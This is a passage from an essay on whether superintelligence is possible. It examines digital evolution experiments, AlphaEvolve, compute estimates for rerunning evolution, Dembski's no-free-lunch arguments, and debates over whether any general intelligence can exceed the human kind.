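Researchers can make programs less brittle by changing the language they are written in. In Avida, the system Adami developed after Tierra, almost any sequence of instructions will run, so most mutations leave a program that still does something. In 2003 Adami and three colleagues, including the biologist Richard Lenski, used Avida to test whether evolution could produce a complex function. At first, their digital organisms could only copy themselves. They earned extra processing time by performing logical operations on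 numbers, and the hardest operation, which compares two numbers to find where their digits agree, earned the most.

The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one that did. The simpler operations had served as stepping stones, and pieces of their code reappeared in the code for the hardest one.

The researchers did not write that code, but they supplied the language, the first self-copying program and the scale of rewards. They also sometimes influenced the results by accident. According to *Digital Evolution*, Adami's team would leave an early version running overnight and find in the morning that a programming error had sent evolution in a strange direction.

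*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, a study of systems like Avida, gives a more favourable picture of the field than Yampolskiy does. It lists tasks on which evolutionary algorithms rival human designers, including steering finless rockets and repairing faulty software. But like Yampolskiy, it says the solutions tend to be limited in complexity.

### Evolution with a language model

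Since Yampolskiy's survey, researchers have learned to avoid most of the broken programs by having a language model suggest changes to the code instead of making them at random. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. The system then shows a language model some of the best versions so far, with their scores, and the model proposes new code. The scoring program tests each proposal, and the system stores the good ones and repeats the cycle.

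AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply some matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, in fewer steps. To multiply two four-by-four matrices, the method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for allocating jobs to machines in Google's data centres and sped up part of the code that trains Google's language models.

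A new way to multiply matrices is more than an adjustment to an old one, so "just optimizations" no longer fairly describes everything evolutionary methods produce. But AlphaEvolve does not meet Yampolskiy's standard of producing software from scratch without human help. People chose the problems and wrote the starting and scoring programs, and the language model had learned to program from code that people wrote. Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks would say that in doing so, people also supplied the intelligence.

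The scoring program also limits what such a system can do. A program can check whether a method for multiplying matrices works and count the multiplications it needs. Nobody knows how to write a program that similarly scores a new scientific theory or a peace treaty. Natural selection needed no such program, because organisms that failed left no descendants.

AlphaEvolve is also a poor model of evolution because its search is not blind. Its language model was trained on a great deal of working code and can make changes for a reason. AlphaEvolve is therefore weak evidence that a rerun of evolution would work, but better evidence for Chalmers's premise 2, that people can do with foresight what natural selection did without it.

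### What a rerun would cost

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons to estimate how much computing power it would take to match evolution by brute force. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, insects have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. A computer would have to simulate 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at a billion times their natural speed to replay a billion years in one year.

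The cost depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the whole replay |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely simple | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which follows the cell's electrical currents | 1,200,000 | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Detailed, with the cell divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

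Shulman and Bostrom also allow for coarser models that treat groups of neurons together, and their full range is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (The inputs they list would put the low end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and even a century at that rate would not have closed the gap.

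Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could use far less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers would not have to evolve a cell's energy supply, because computers run on electricity. They could also avoid repeating mutations that are always lethal, and they could select for intelligence with a series of gradually harder tests, which never happened in nature. Shulman and Bostrom say these measures might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing between these figures.

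The estimate covers only brains, so simulating bodies and surroundings may require more computation. Simulating the whole environment in full physical detail would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would be necessary, because an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of the ancient Earth.

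Yampolskiy also quotes a 2015 estimate by Hanna Landenmark, Duncan Forgan and Charles Cockell that treats the reading of DNA as computation. They calculated that if all the DNA on Earth were active at once, it would perform about 10<sup>39</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>22</sup> times as many as the supercomputer Tianhe-2. Most of that DNA belongs to organisms without brains, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computation it took to evolve intelligence.

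Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total number of operations instead of a speed in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment performed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, and multiplied this by roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution to get 10<sup>41</sup> operations. A computer running for a year at the speeds Shulman and Bostrom give would perform between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations, so her total falls within their range.

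The largest AI training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as large. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that figure in about 20 years.

Growth at that rate is very unlikely to last so long. At the pace that Shulman and Bostrom cite, hardware would become about a thousand times better in 20 years, and the rest of the growth would have to come from higher spending. Spending on a single run would have to rise from $100 million today to about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> dollars, more than 100,000 times what the world produces in a year. With current technology, a brute-force rerun of evolution is impossible in practice.

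A more efficient search could require far less computation. If engineers could cut Cotra's figure of 10^41 by a factor of 10^10, the same rate of growth would close the remaining gap in about six years. If they could cut it by a factor of 10^15, the largest training run would already have been big enough.

### The planets where evolution failed

All these estimates assume that one planet is enough. To examine how anyone could know this, Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life eventually develop intelligent life. In the second, Hard Intelligence, evolution needs so much luck that only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever does.

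Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it evolved. Judging the odds from our own case is like estimating the odds of a lottery by interviewing only its winners, who would all have winning tickets whether the odds were one in ten or one in a billion. Because of this observation selection effect, people cannot simply infer from their own existence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

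If Hard Intelligence is true, someone would have to simulate something like 10<sup>1000</sup> planets to be confident of evolving an intelligent creature. Reducing the computation by a factor of 10<sup>25</sup> would still leave it infeasible.

How much people can learn from their own existence depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

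According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that God created. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence for tails, since tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

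Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, because that hypothesis implies 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers as the alternative. Even very strong evidence against it would hardly matter. Many philosophers find this suspicious, because it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. The assumption would also make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they had given the idea any probability above zero.

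With the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that people evolved favours neither possibility, so one needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Abilities that evolved more than once are a good source, because observers are bound to find that intelligence arose in their own ancestors but are not bound to find that anything similar arose in other lineages.

The step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals does not seem to have required extraordinary luck, because it happened separately in the lines leading to humans, octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from the human one about 300 million years ago, also use tools. One captive crow,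 Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

This evidence has gaps. The wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once, and it may have had some other rare feature that all its clever descendants needed. No other line has reached human-level intelligence, although that may be because the first species to reach it takes over and prevents others from reaching it. Crow brains may also work in a way that could never be extended to human intelligence, just as chess programs cannot be extended to every other task.

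The timing of evolution is a second kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to appear, about 4 billion years, is not very different from the total time the Earth can support life. He took that total to be about 10 billion years, while Shulman and Bostrom, using later estimates, put it at about 5.5 billion. If intelligence usually appeared much faster, people would probably have found themselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet can support life, and that the Earth was one of the rare exceptions.

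The same reasoning also limits the number of lucky steps. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Among planets that complete them within a habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. The Earth had about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left when people appeared, so t/T is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup> or 21% of successful planets would have finished this early, compared with about one in five billion with a hundred hard steps.

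Evolution therefore probably did not need hundreds of hard steps, and at most one probably occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated. But the formula limits only the number of steps, not their difficulty, so a single step could have been arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve and gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support, but that Hard Intelligence remains possible.

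Even Hard Intelligence would not make AI impossible. Natural selection never produced a radio transmitter, yet engineers built one within a decade of the discovery of radio waves. Each stage in an organ's evolution has to be good enough for its owner to survive, whereas engineers can scrap a design they can't improve and start again. Engineers can also study the brain as a working example, which could shorten their search. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that people will ever learn much from the brain about how it works, but if engineers can learn even part of this, they would not need the same luck that evolution did.

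## Must a search be given the intelligence it finds?

Dembski, Marks and the engineer Eric Holloway argue that a search finds only what someone has already put into it, so engineers cannot make up for evolution's reliance on luck by searching more cleverly. In outline:

1. Without information about its target, a search does no better on average than blind guessing.
2. Blind guessing has practically no chance of finding anything as complex as an intelligent system.
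3. So any search that finds one had information about it from the start.
4. That information must have come from an intelligent being.
5. So neither evolution nor a computer program creates intelligence.

They use "search" in a broad sense. Evolution is a search among possible organisms, and training a neural network is a search among possible settings of its adjustable numbers.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

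The first step relies on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns searches that test one possibility at a time and never test the same one twice. Any two such searches do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the possibilities.

The smallest interesting case has three inputs and two possible outputs. Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each hold either a coin (1) or nothing (0), which gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible arrangements. One person opens the boxes in the order A, B, C and another in the order A, C, B, and each stops at the first coin.

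| Contents of A, B, C | Boxes opened in order A, B, C | Boxes opened in order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no coin | no coin |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each order takes 11 openings in total. Choosing the next box based on what the last one held would not help. If A is empty, four arrangements remain, and B and C each hold a coin in two of them.

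Wolpert gave a more striking example in a review of Dembski's book *No Free Lunch*, which an internet forum reproduced as *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002). Averaged over all possible surfaces, someone looking for a high point does no better by walking uphill than by walking downhill.

### Active information and Dawkins's phrase

In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) propose a measure of how much a search improves on guessing. If p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the actual search does, the "active information" is log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) bits. Each bit represents a doubling of the chance of success.

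One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. A thief with time to try eight of the 100,000 combinations has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. If she learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and her chance rises to 8 in 3,125. This is 32 times as high, so the tip provides 5 bits of information. If the tip is false, following it leaves her no chance, and she would do better to guess at random.

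They also discuss a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how selection accumulates small improvements. The program starts with 28 random characters and makes copies of them with occasional errors. It keeps whichever copy is closest to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*, and repeats the process. One of Dawkins's runs reached the phrase in 43 generations.

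With 26 letters and a space, there are 27<sup>28</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, possible strings of 28 characters, so a single blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/27<sup>28</sup>. The program is almost certain to succeed eventually, so q is about 1. Its active information is log<sub>2</sub>(27<sup>28</sup>) = 28 × 4.755, or about 133 bits. Faster computers would hardly help blind guessing, because doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit.

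The 133 bits come from the scoring rule, which contains the whole phrase, so every comparison gives the program some information about the answer. Dembski and Marks analyse a version that reveals which letters are correct and keeps them. In it, 26 guesses are enough to identify a phrase of any length, because one can try all As, then all Bs, and so on. Dawkins's program did not lock letters in place, and *Commentary on William A. Dembski's "No Free Lunch"* criticises Dembski's book for attributing steps to the program that Dawkins never described.

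Dembski and Marks are right that this program finds only what Dawkins gave it. Dawkins warned that evolution has no such distant goal. But engineers usually run a search because they don't know the answer. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a method for multiplying matrices that was not in the program that scored its attempts.

### Where the information comes from

Active information is by definition positive whenever a search beats guessing, since log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) is above zero exactly when q is greater than p. So it is trivially true that no search beats guessing without active information, and this does not show where the information came from. Even making more guesses adds active information. Dembski and Marks calculate that two guesses instead of one provide 1 bit, and 1,024 guesses provide 10, although nobody has supplied any knowledge of the target.

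The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a programmer had to write. Suppose the target is a row of a thousand 1s, and a program changes one binary digit at a time, keeping the change if the number of 1s goes up. A blind guess has a 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup> chance of hitting the target, so this one-line rule provides about 1,000 bits. With a million digits, the same line would provide about a million bits.

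Dembski therefore needs a further argument to show that the information came from an intelligence, which he calls displacement in *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*. He argues that the guidance that makes a search succeed must itself be found, and that finding it is at least as hard as the original search. In Dawkins's case, there is a scoring rule for each of the 1.2 × 10<sup>40</sup> strings. Someone who picked one of these rules at random would be no more likely to get the line from *Hamlet* than someone who picked a string at random. A search for the right rule would need guidance too, and so on without end. Dembski thinks only an intelligence can stop this regress.

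This argument assumes that, without an intelligence, the scoring rule would be chosen at random from all possible rules. But the laws of electromagnetism determine how a bent wire picks up a radio signal, so nobody has to choose that rule. Mark Perakh, a physicist and critic of intelligent design, objects in *Dembski "Displaces Darwinism" mathematically* (2005) that Dembski offers no argument for his claim that only an intelligence can assist a search. He points out that natural selection can assist one too.

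Dembski can still ask why nature has laws that make such searches possible. In a 2002 critique for TalkOrigins, Richard Wein concluded that this question is all that remains of Dembski's argument. It amounts to the old fine-tuning argument, that the universe suits life too well for this to be an accident. Even if that argument is sound, it gives no reason to think superintelligence impossible, because a machine would be in the same universe as people and could use the same regularities.

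Dembski says the no-free-lunch theorems are only one instance of displacement, although *Icons of ID* (2004) points out that in 1999 he had presented his results as essentially a corollary of those theorems. Dembski also says that nobody can strictly prove the general principle of displacement, and compares it to the Church–Turing thesis for that reason. If so, evidence could overturn the principle, unlike the theorem that no program can solve the halting problem.

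### Small steps in a world with patterns

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most possible problems have no pattern at all. Suppose instead that the contents of the three boxes can change at most once along the row. This excludes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. For the five remaining arrangements with a coin, the order A, B, C takes 8 openings in total and the order A, C, B takes 7. An empty A now makes it more likely that B is empty too, so C is the better box to try next.

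Dembski and Marks accept that a search can beat the average on a particular class of problems. They count knowledge of a pattern in those problems as information that the programmer has put into the search. But this is very little information, since someone can know the pattern and have no idea where the coin is.

*Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed* (2011), a reply to Holloway, applies the point to evolution. If every assignment of fitness to DNA sequences were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would affect its fitness as drastically as changing all of them. Most real mutations are much milder, and organisms with similar DNA usually have similar fitness. Natural selection can therefore make progress in small steps.

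Holloway doubts that a search can get far by small steps. He compares evolution to a word ladder, a game in which the player changes one letter at a time and must make a real word at every step (*Evolution And Artificial Intelligence Face The Same Basic Problem*, Mind Matters, 2020). CAT can become DOG by way of COT and COG, but no ladder leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. Holloway thinks evolving a complex organism is more like the second task. He takes the underlying objection from the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, who cited the brittleness of computer programs at a 1966 symposium on evolution.

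The longer ladder fails partly because the game allows only one kind of change. DNA can also gain and lose letters. A player allowed to add one letter at each step can go from I to IN, SIN, SING, STING, STRING, STARING, STARTING and STARTLING.

The game also requires the player to reach one particular word. Dembski calculates that a random chain of 100 amino acids has about 1 chance in 10<sup>130</sup> of being a particular protein. Perakh replies that evolution has no particular protein as its target, and that selection will preserve any useful protein. Dembski answers, in a passage quoted in *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005), that some targets are objective, such as all the polymers above a certain strength. That is true, but such a target may include a great many polymers, so his figure for one protein does not apply to it. Perakh's reply is less useful in defence of AI, because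 people usually choose their programs' goals.

Whether a series of small improvements exists depends on what one is searching. Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes an experiment with simple rules that generate patterns. The experimenter changed the rules at random and kept any change that made the pattern last at least as long as before, but not for ever. The process almost always made progress, and it produced elaborate patterns that lasted for hundreds of steps. The experimenter chose the goal but did not design the rules that achieved it. Neural networks also suit gradual improvement, because a slight change to one of a network's numbers usually changes its answers only slightly and seldom stops it working.

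### When the searchers compete

Wolpert severely criticized Dembski's use of his theorem. He called the argument "written in jello" because Dembski never specified the quantities the theorem requires. He also objected that the theorem concerns a search with a fixed fitness function, whereas species change the conditions for one another. If foxes become faster, for example, a rabbit that used to be fast enough may no longer be. Wolpert said that recent results showed the theorem did not hold for such co-evolution.

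In a competition, one search method can do better than another on average over all possible results. Suppose a club has two players, X and Y, and wants to send one who will beat both of two rivals. Each of the four possible games is a fixed win or loss, so there are 16 possible tables of results. The club can hold two trial games before choosing. One plan is to play X against both rivals, then send her if she wins both games and Y if she doesn't. This plan picks a player who beats both rivals in 7 of the 16 tables. Another plan is to play X and Y against the first rival only and send a winner, which succeeds in 6.

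Neither plan contains information about which player is stronger, yet one does better when averaged over all possible tables. This can happen because the club judges its choice partly by games it never held. The example is relevant to AI because some programs learn games by playing copies of themselves.

Dembski had answered the point about co-evolution in *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, his reply to the biologist Allen Orr, who had also raised it. He argued that one can redescribe co-evolution as a search with a single fixed fitness function, and that somebody still has to specify how the species affect one another. In 2005 Wolpert emailed him a paper on these exceptions. According to *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise*, whose author received the emails, Dembski replied that his own result "subsumed" Wolpert's, and Wolpert asked him to read the paper before criticizing it.

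Describing the club's problem differently would not remove the 7-to-6 advantage, because the count already includes every possible table. But an advantage that small could not explain the evolution of a brain. Patterns in the world are a much more important reason why searches succeed.

### Learning what nobody programmed

Holloway asks how a mechanical process could learn anything from its environment beyond what its source code contains. It can learn by taking in data. A program that forecasts temperatures can compare its forecasts with thermometer readings and correct itself, even if its programmers know nothing about the local weather. Holloway himself calls the dataset "the source of the information that makes AI work" in *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (Mind Matters).

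Dembski and Marks offer a way to measure this. They calculate that knowing how common each letter is in English is worth 0.709 bits per character, or about 20 of the 133 bits for a typical passage as long as Dawkins's phrase. A program can get those 20 bits by counting letters in a library. The same knowledge would hinder a search for a passage from *Gadsby*, a novel without the letter E, so what a program learns helps only if the target follows the same pattern.

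Dembski's law, as described in the ID the Future podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), is that a search redistributes information from existing sources and never creates it from nothing. People supply much of the information when a machine learns from human writing, but no person supplies the contents of a thermometer reading or a telescope image. A machine that learned from the world would obey this law and could still become more capable than the people who built it.

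In 2020 researchers at Google described a program that combined mathematical operations at random, tested the results on simple tasks such as telling cats from trucks, and kept the better ones. It rediscovered neural networks and other standard methods. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett objected in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) that no search is good at everything, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. Holloway added that humans are the only known source of the fundamental insights AI needs.

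Bartlett is right about the theorem. Some critics also use it to argue that no intelligence can be truly general, but a superintelligence would only have to be better than people at the problems that arise in this world. The theorem applies to people too. Someone who opens box A and finds it empty has no better idea than a program where to look next, unless she knows something about how the boxes were filled.

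To exempt people from the theorem, Holloway would have to show that they can know about the unopened boxes without evidence. Not all of his allies treat the mind as an exception to computation. Winston Ewert, who has worked with Dembski and Marks, discussed his chapter "The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm and Its Implications" in ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026). If the mind is an algorithm, a computer could in principle run it, no matter who or what produced the algorithm.

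A search with no assumptions about its problem is hopeless for both people and machines. People start with assumptions from evolution and culture, and programmers can give a machine similar ones or let it learn its own. The theorem does not imply that the human assumptions are the best possible, nor does it limit how much a machine can learn from a world that has patterns.

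## Is there any general intelligence above the human kind?

A machine can be more intelligent than people only if "more intelligent" has a meaning that applies to both. Some critics think it has no such meaning. Others accept that it does, but think nothing could be more intelligent than people, except perhaps in speed. If either group is right, superintelligence is impossible even if engineers can build machines that think.

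### No ladder of minds

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He says believers in superintelligence picture a line with a small animal near one end, a genius further along and a machine beyond both. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to people, although every living species has been evolving for equally long. Zoologists can't rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus, a cat and a gorilla by intelligence, as they could if minds formed a line. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

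A single scale of intelligence works better among people. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who shares many of Kelly's doubts, notes in The Intrinsic Perspective that a person's IQ stays fairly stable throughout life and predicts much of what people associate with intelligence. A single score can do this because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Octopuses and machines might not show the same pattern, and Hoel thinks an IQ test would be useless for rating a superintelligence.

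Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale, but a comparison doesn't always need one. Suppose researchers score a machine and the best human specialist in each field out of 100 on five tasks:

| Task | Best human specialist | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 95 |
| Diagnosing illnesses | 70 | 90 |
| Designing engines | 65 | 85 |
| Negotiating contracts | 75 | 80 |
| Calming a frightened child | 80 | 85 |

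The machine is better at all five tasks, so we can say it is better overall without deciding how much a proof counts relative to a diagnosis. If the tasks have non-negative weights w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>5</sub> that add up to 1, the machine's overall lead is 35w<sub>1</sub> + 20w<sub>2</sub> + 20w<sub>3</sub> + 5w<sub>4</sub> + 5w<sub>5</sub>, which is always positive.

If the machine scored only 50 with the frightened child, the result would depend on how the tasks were weighted. With the other four tasks weighted equally, the machine would stay ahead until that task counted for 40% of the total. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest, which allows a few exceptions but doesn't specify how many.

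Kelly expects machines to exceed people "in many dimensions". But he predicts that no single machine will outdo people at everything, just as no single industrial machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This second claim is a prediction about engineering, and it makes sense only if "better than people at everything" means something.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) reaches a similar prediction from a list of 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He argues that none reduces to the others, so no single advance in design can produce AGI. Even if he is right, engineers could meet the requirements one by one.

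### A scale for every possible agent

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale after all. They defined an agent's universal intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in every environment that a computer could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

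On this measure, one agent can outscore another without being better at everything. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs it, called the reference machine. Suppose that on one reference machine the program for a maze is 3 bits long and the program for a card game is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent Q scores 0.5 and 1. Counting only these two environments, P's total is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and Q's is about 0.094. On a second reference machine, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3. P's total is then about 0.053 and Q's about 0.141, so their order is reversed.

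Changing the reference machine changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, which is enough to translate between the two languages. Mathematicians can often ignore a fixed difference in program length, but here a difference of 100 bits can multiply a weight by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

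They also showed that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because one can always invent an environment that rewards exactly what the second agent does. A stone, for example, wins a game that rewards keeping still. A machine that beats people at every conceivable task is therefore impossible, but only because some conceivable tasks are absurd. The claim that superintelligence is possible has to be about tasks that matter to someone, as Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" implies.

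Hoel argues that even Einstein would score low on the measure, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. If so, the measure leaves a lot of room for scores higher than people's.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is an AGI without naming the tasks. He defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must satisfy nine requirements, including learning from experience, combining skills and following constraints. Breadth, for example, requires the agent to reach a set score on a randomly chosen task with at least a set probability, such as 95%.

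His first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI for one distribution of tasks but not for another. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly. The agent can count as an AGI if the distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second.

The next theorem concerns changes in the distribution of tasks. Suppose an agent is allowed to fail at 5% of tasks, and there is some task it cannot do. If that task comes to make up 6% of the tasks it meets, the agent no longer satisfies the breadth requirement. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", but his proof covers only changes larger than the allowed failure rate. A smaller change is enough only if the agent was already failing at some tasks. An agent that failed at 1% of tasks would still pass after a change of 4%.

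He also proves that an agent's lowest average score across all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. People do no better by this standard, since everyone does very badly at some task. Another result is that the average gap between an agent's scores on n practice tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information the agent retains about the practice tasks. Majumdar presents this as a limit on transfer, but it limits only how misleading the practice scores can be. An agent with excellent practice scores could do equally well on new tasks.

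Finally, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a relative of the halting theorem, to argue that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. He concludes that self-improvement makes no sense as a plan if each system must certify that its successor is an AGI. But Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever. If the agents have a time limit and the list of tasks is finite, a tester can in principle run each agent on every task. Even without a perfect test, an engineer can find good evidence that a new system is better than the old one.

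None of this counts against progress in AI, as Majumdar says. He concludes that claims about AGI are undefined, not false, until someone specifies the tasks and the budget. After that, it makes sense to ask whether and when a system will meet the standard. Some comparisons also don't depend on the distribution of tasks. The machine in the first table would have a higher average than the human specialists under every distribution of those five tasks.

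### Specialists and trade-offs

Hoel's own objection is that a gain in one ability brings a loss in another. He imagines a "superorganism" that withstands heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such a creature, he argues, because adapting to one environment makes an organism less fit for others. He thinks minds face the same trade-off, so no single brain or network could play perfect Go and also move with agility, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers. He treats the no-free-lunch theorem as one instance of this principle, which he supports mainly by analogy.

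Kelly makes the same point with a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. He says a system that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a system built for that task.

A superintelligence only has to be better than people, who face trade-offs too. The trade-off argument would be a good reply to someone who expected a machine to be perfect at everything. One of Hoel's readers suggested that there is a boundary beyond which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, and that people may be a long way inside it.

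Suppose a mind's scores in medicine and music can add up to at most 100. A person scores 30 in medicine and 40 in music. A machine that scores 50 in each reaches that limit and beats the person at both, even though a machine that did only medicine could score 100 in it.

The boundary also depends on the mind's resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a building. Unlike an orca, which can't change its body, a computer can also switch programs.

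Kelly argues that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a maximum, and asks why people couldn't already be at it. The same reader answered that speed is limited by the speed of light, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards. Intelligence has a limit, but Kelly's argument doesn't show that this limit is near the human level.

When Hoel first published his essay in July 2017, he could cite an experiment in which no game-playing program did well across a whole set of computer games. In a later note he conceded that single systems could now do well at many tasks, and said he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

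Two leading AI researchers disagreed about the same issue in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't remember enough possible sequences of moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

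LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. For example, a panel of 30 lights, each on or off, can show about a billion patterns. If a rule assigned "yes" or "no" at random to every pattern, someone who saw one per second would need 34 years to see them all once, and she could never remember the answers, which a phone could store in 134 megabytes.

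Hassabis and LeCun are both right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun what it can learn with the resources it has. Neither claim is a reason to think that machines cannot surpass people. If human abilities are a narrow specialisation, machines have more room to exceed them, as they have in chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it isn't difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

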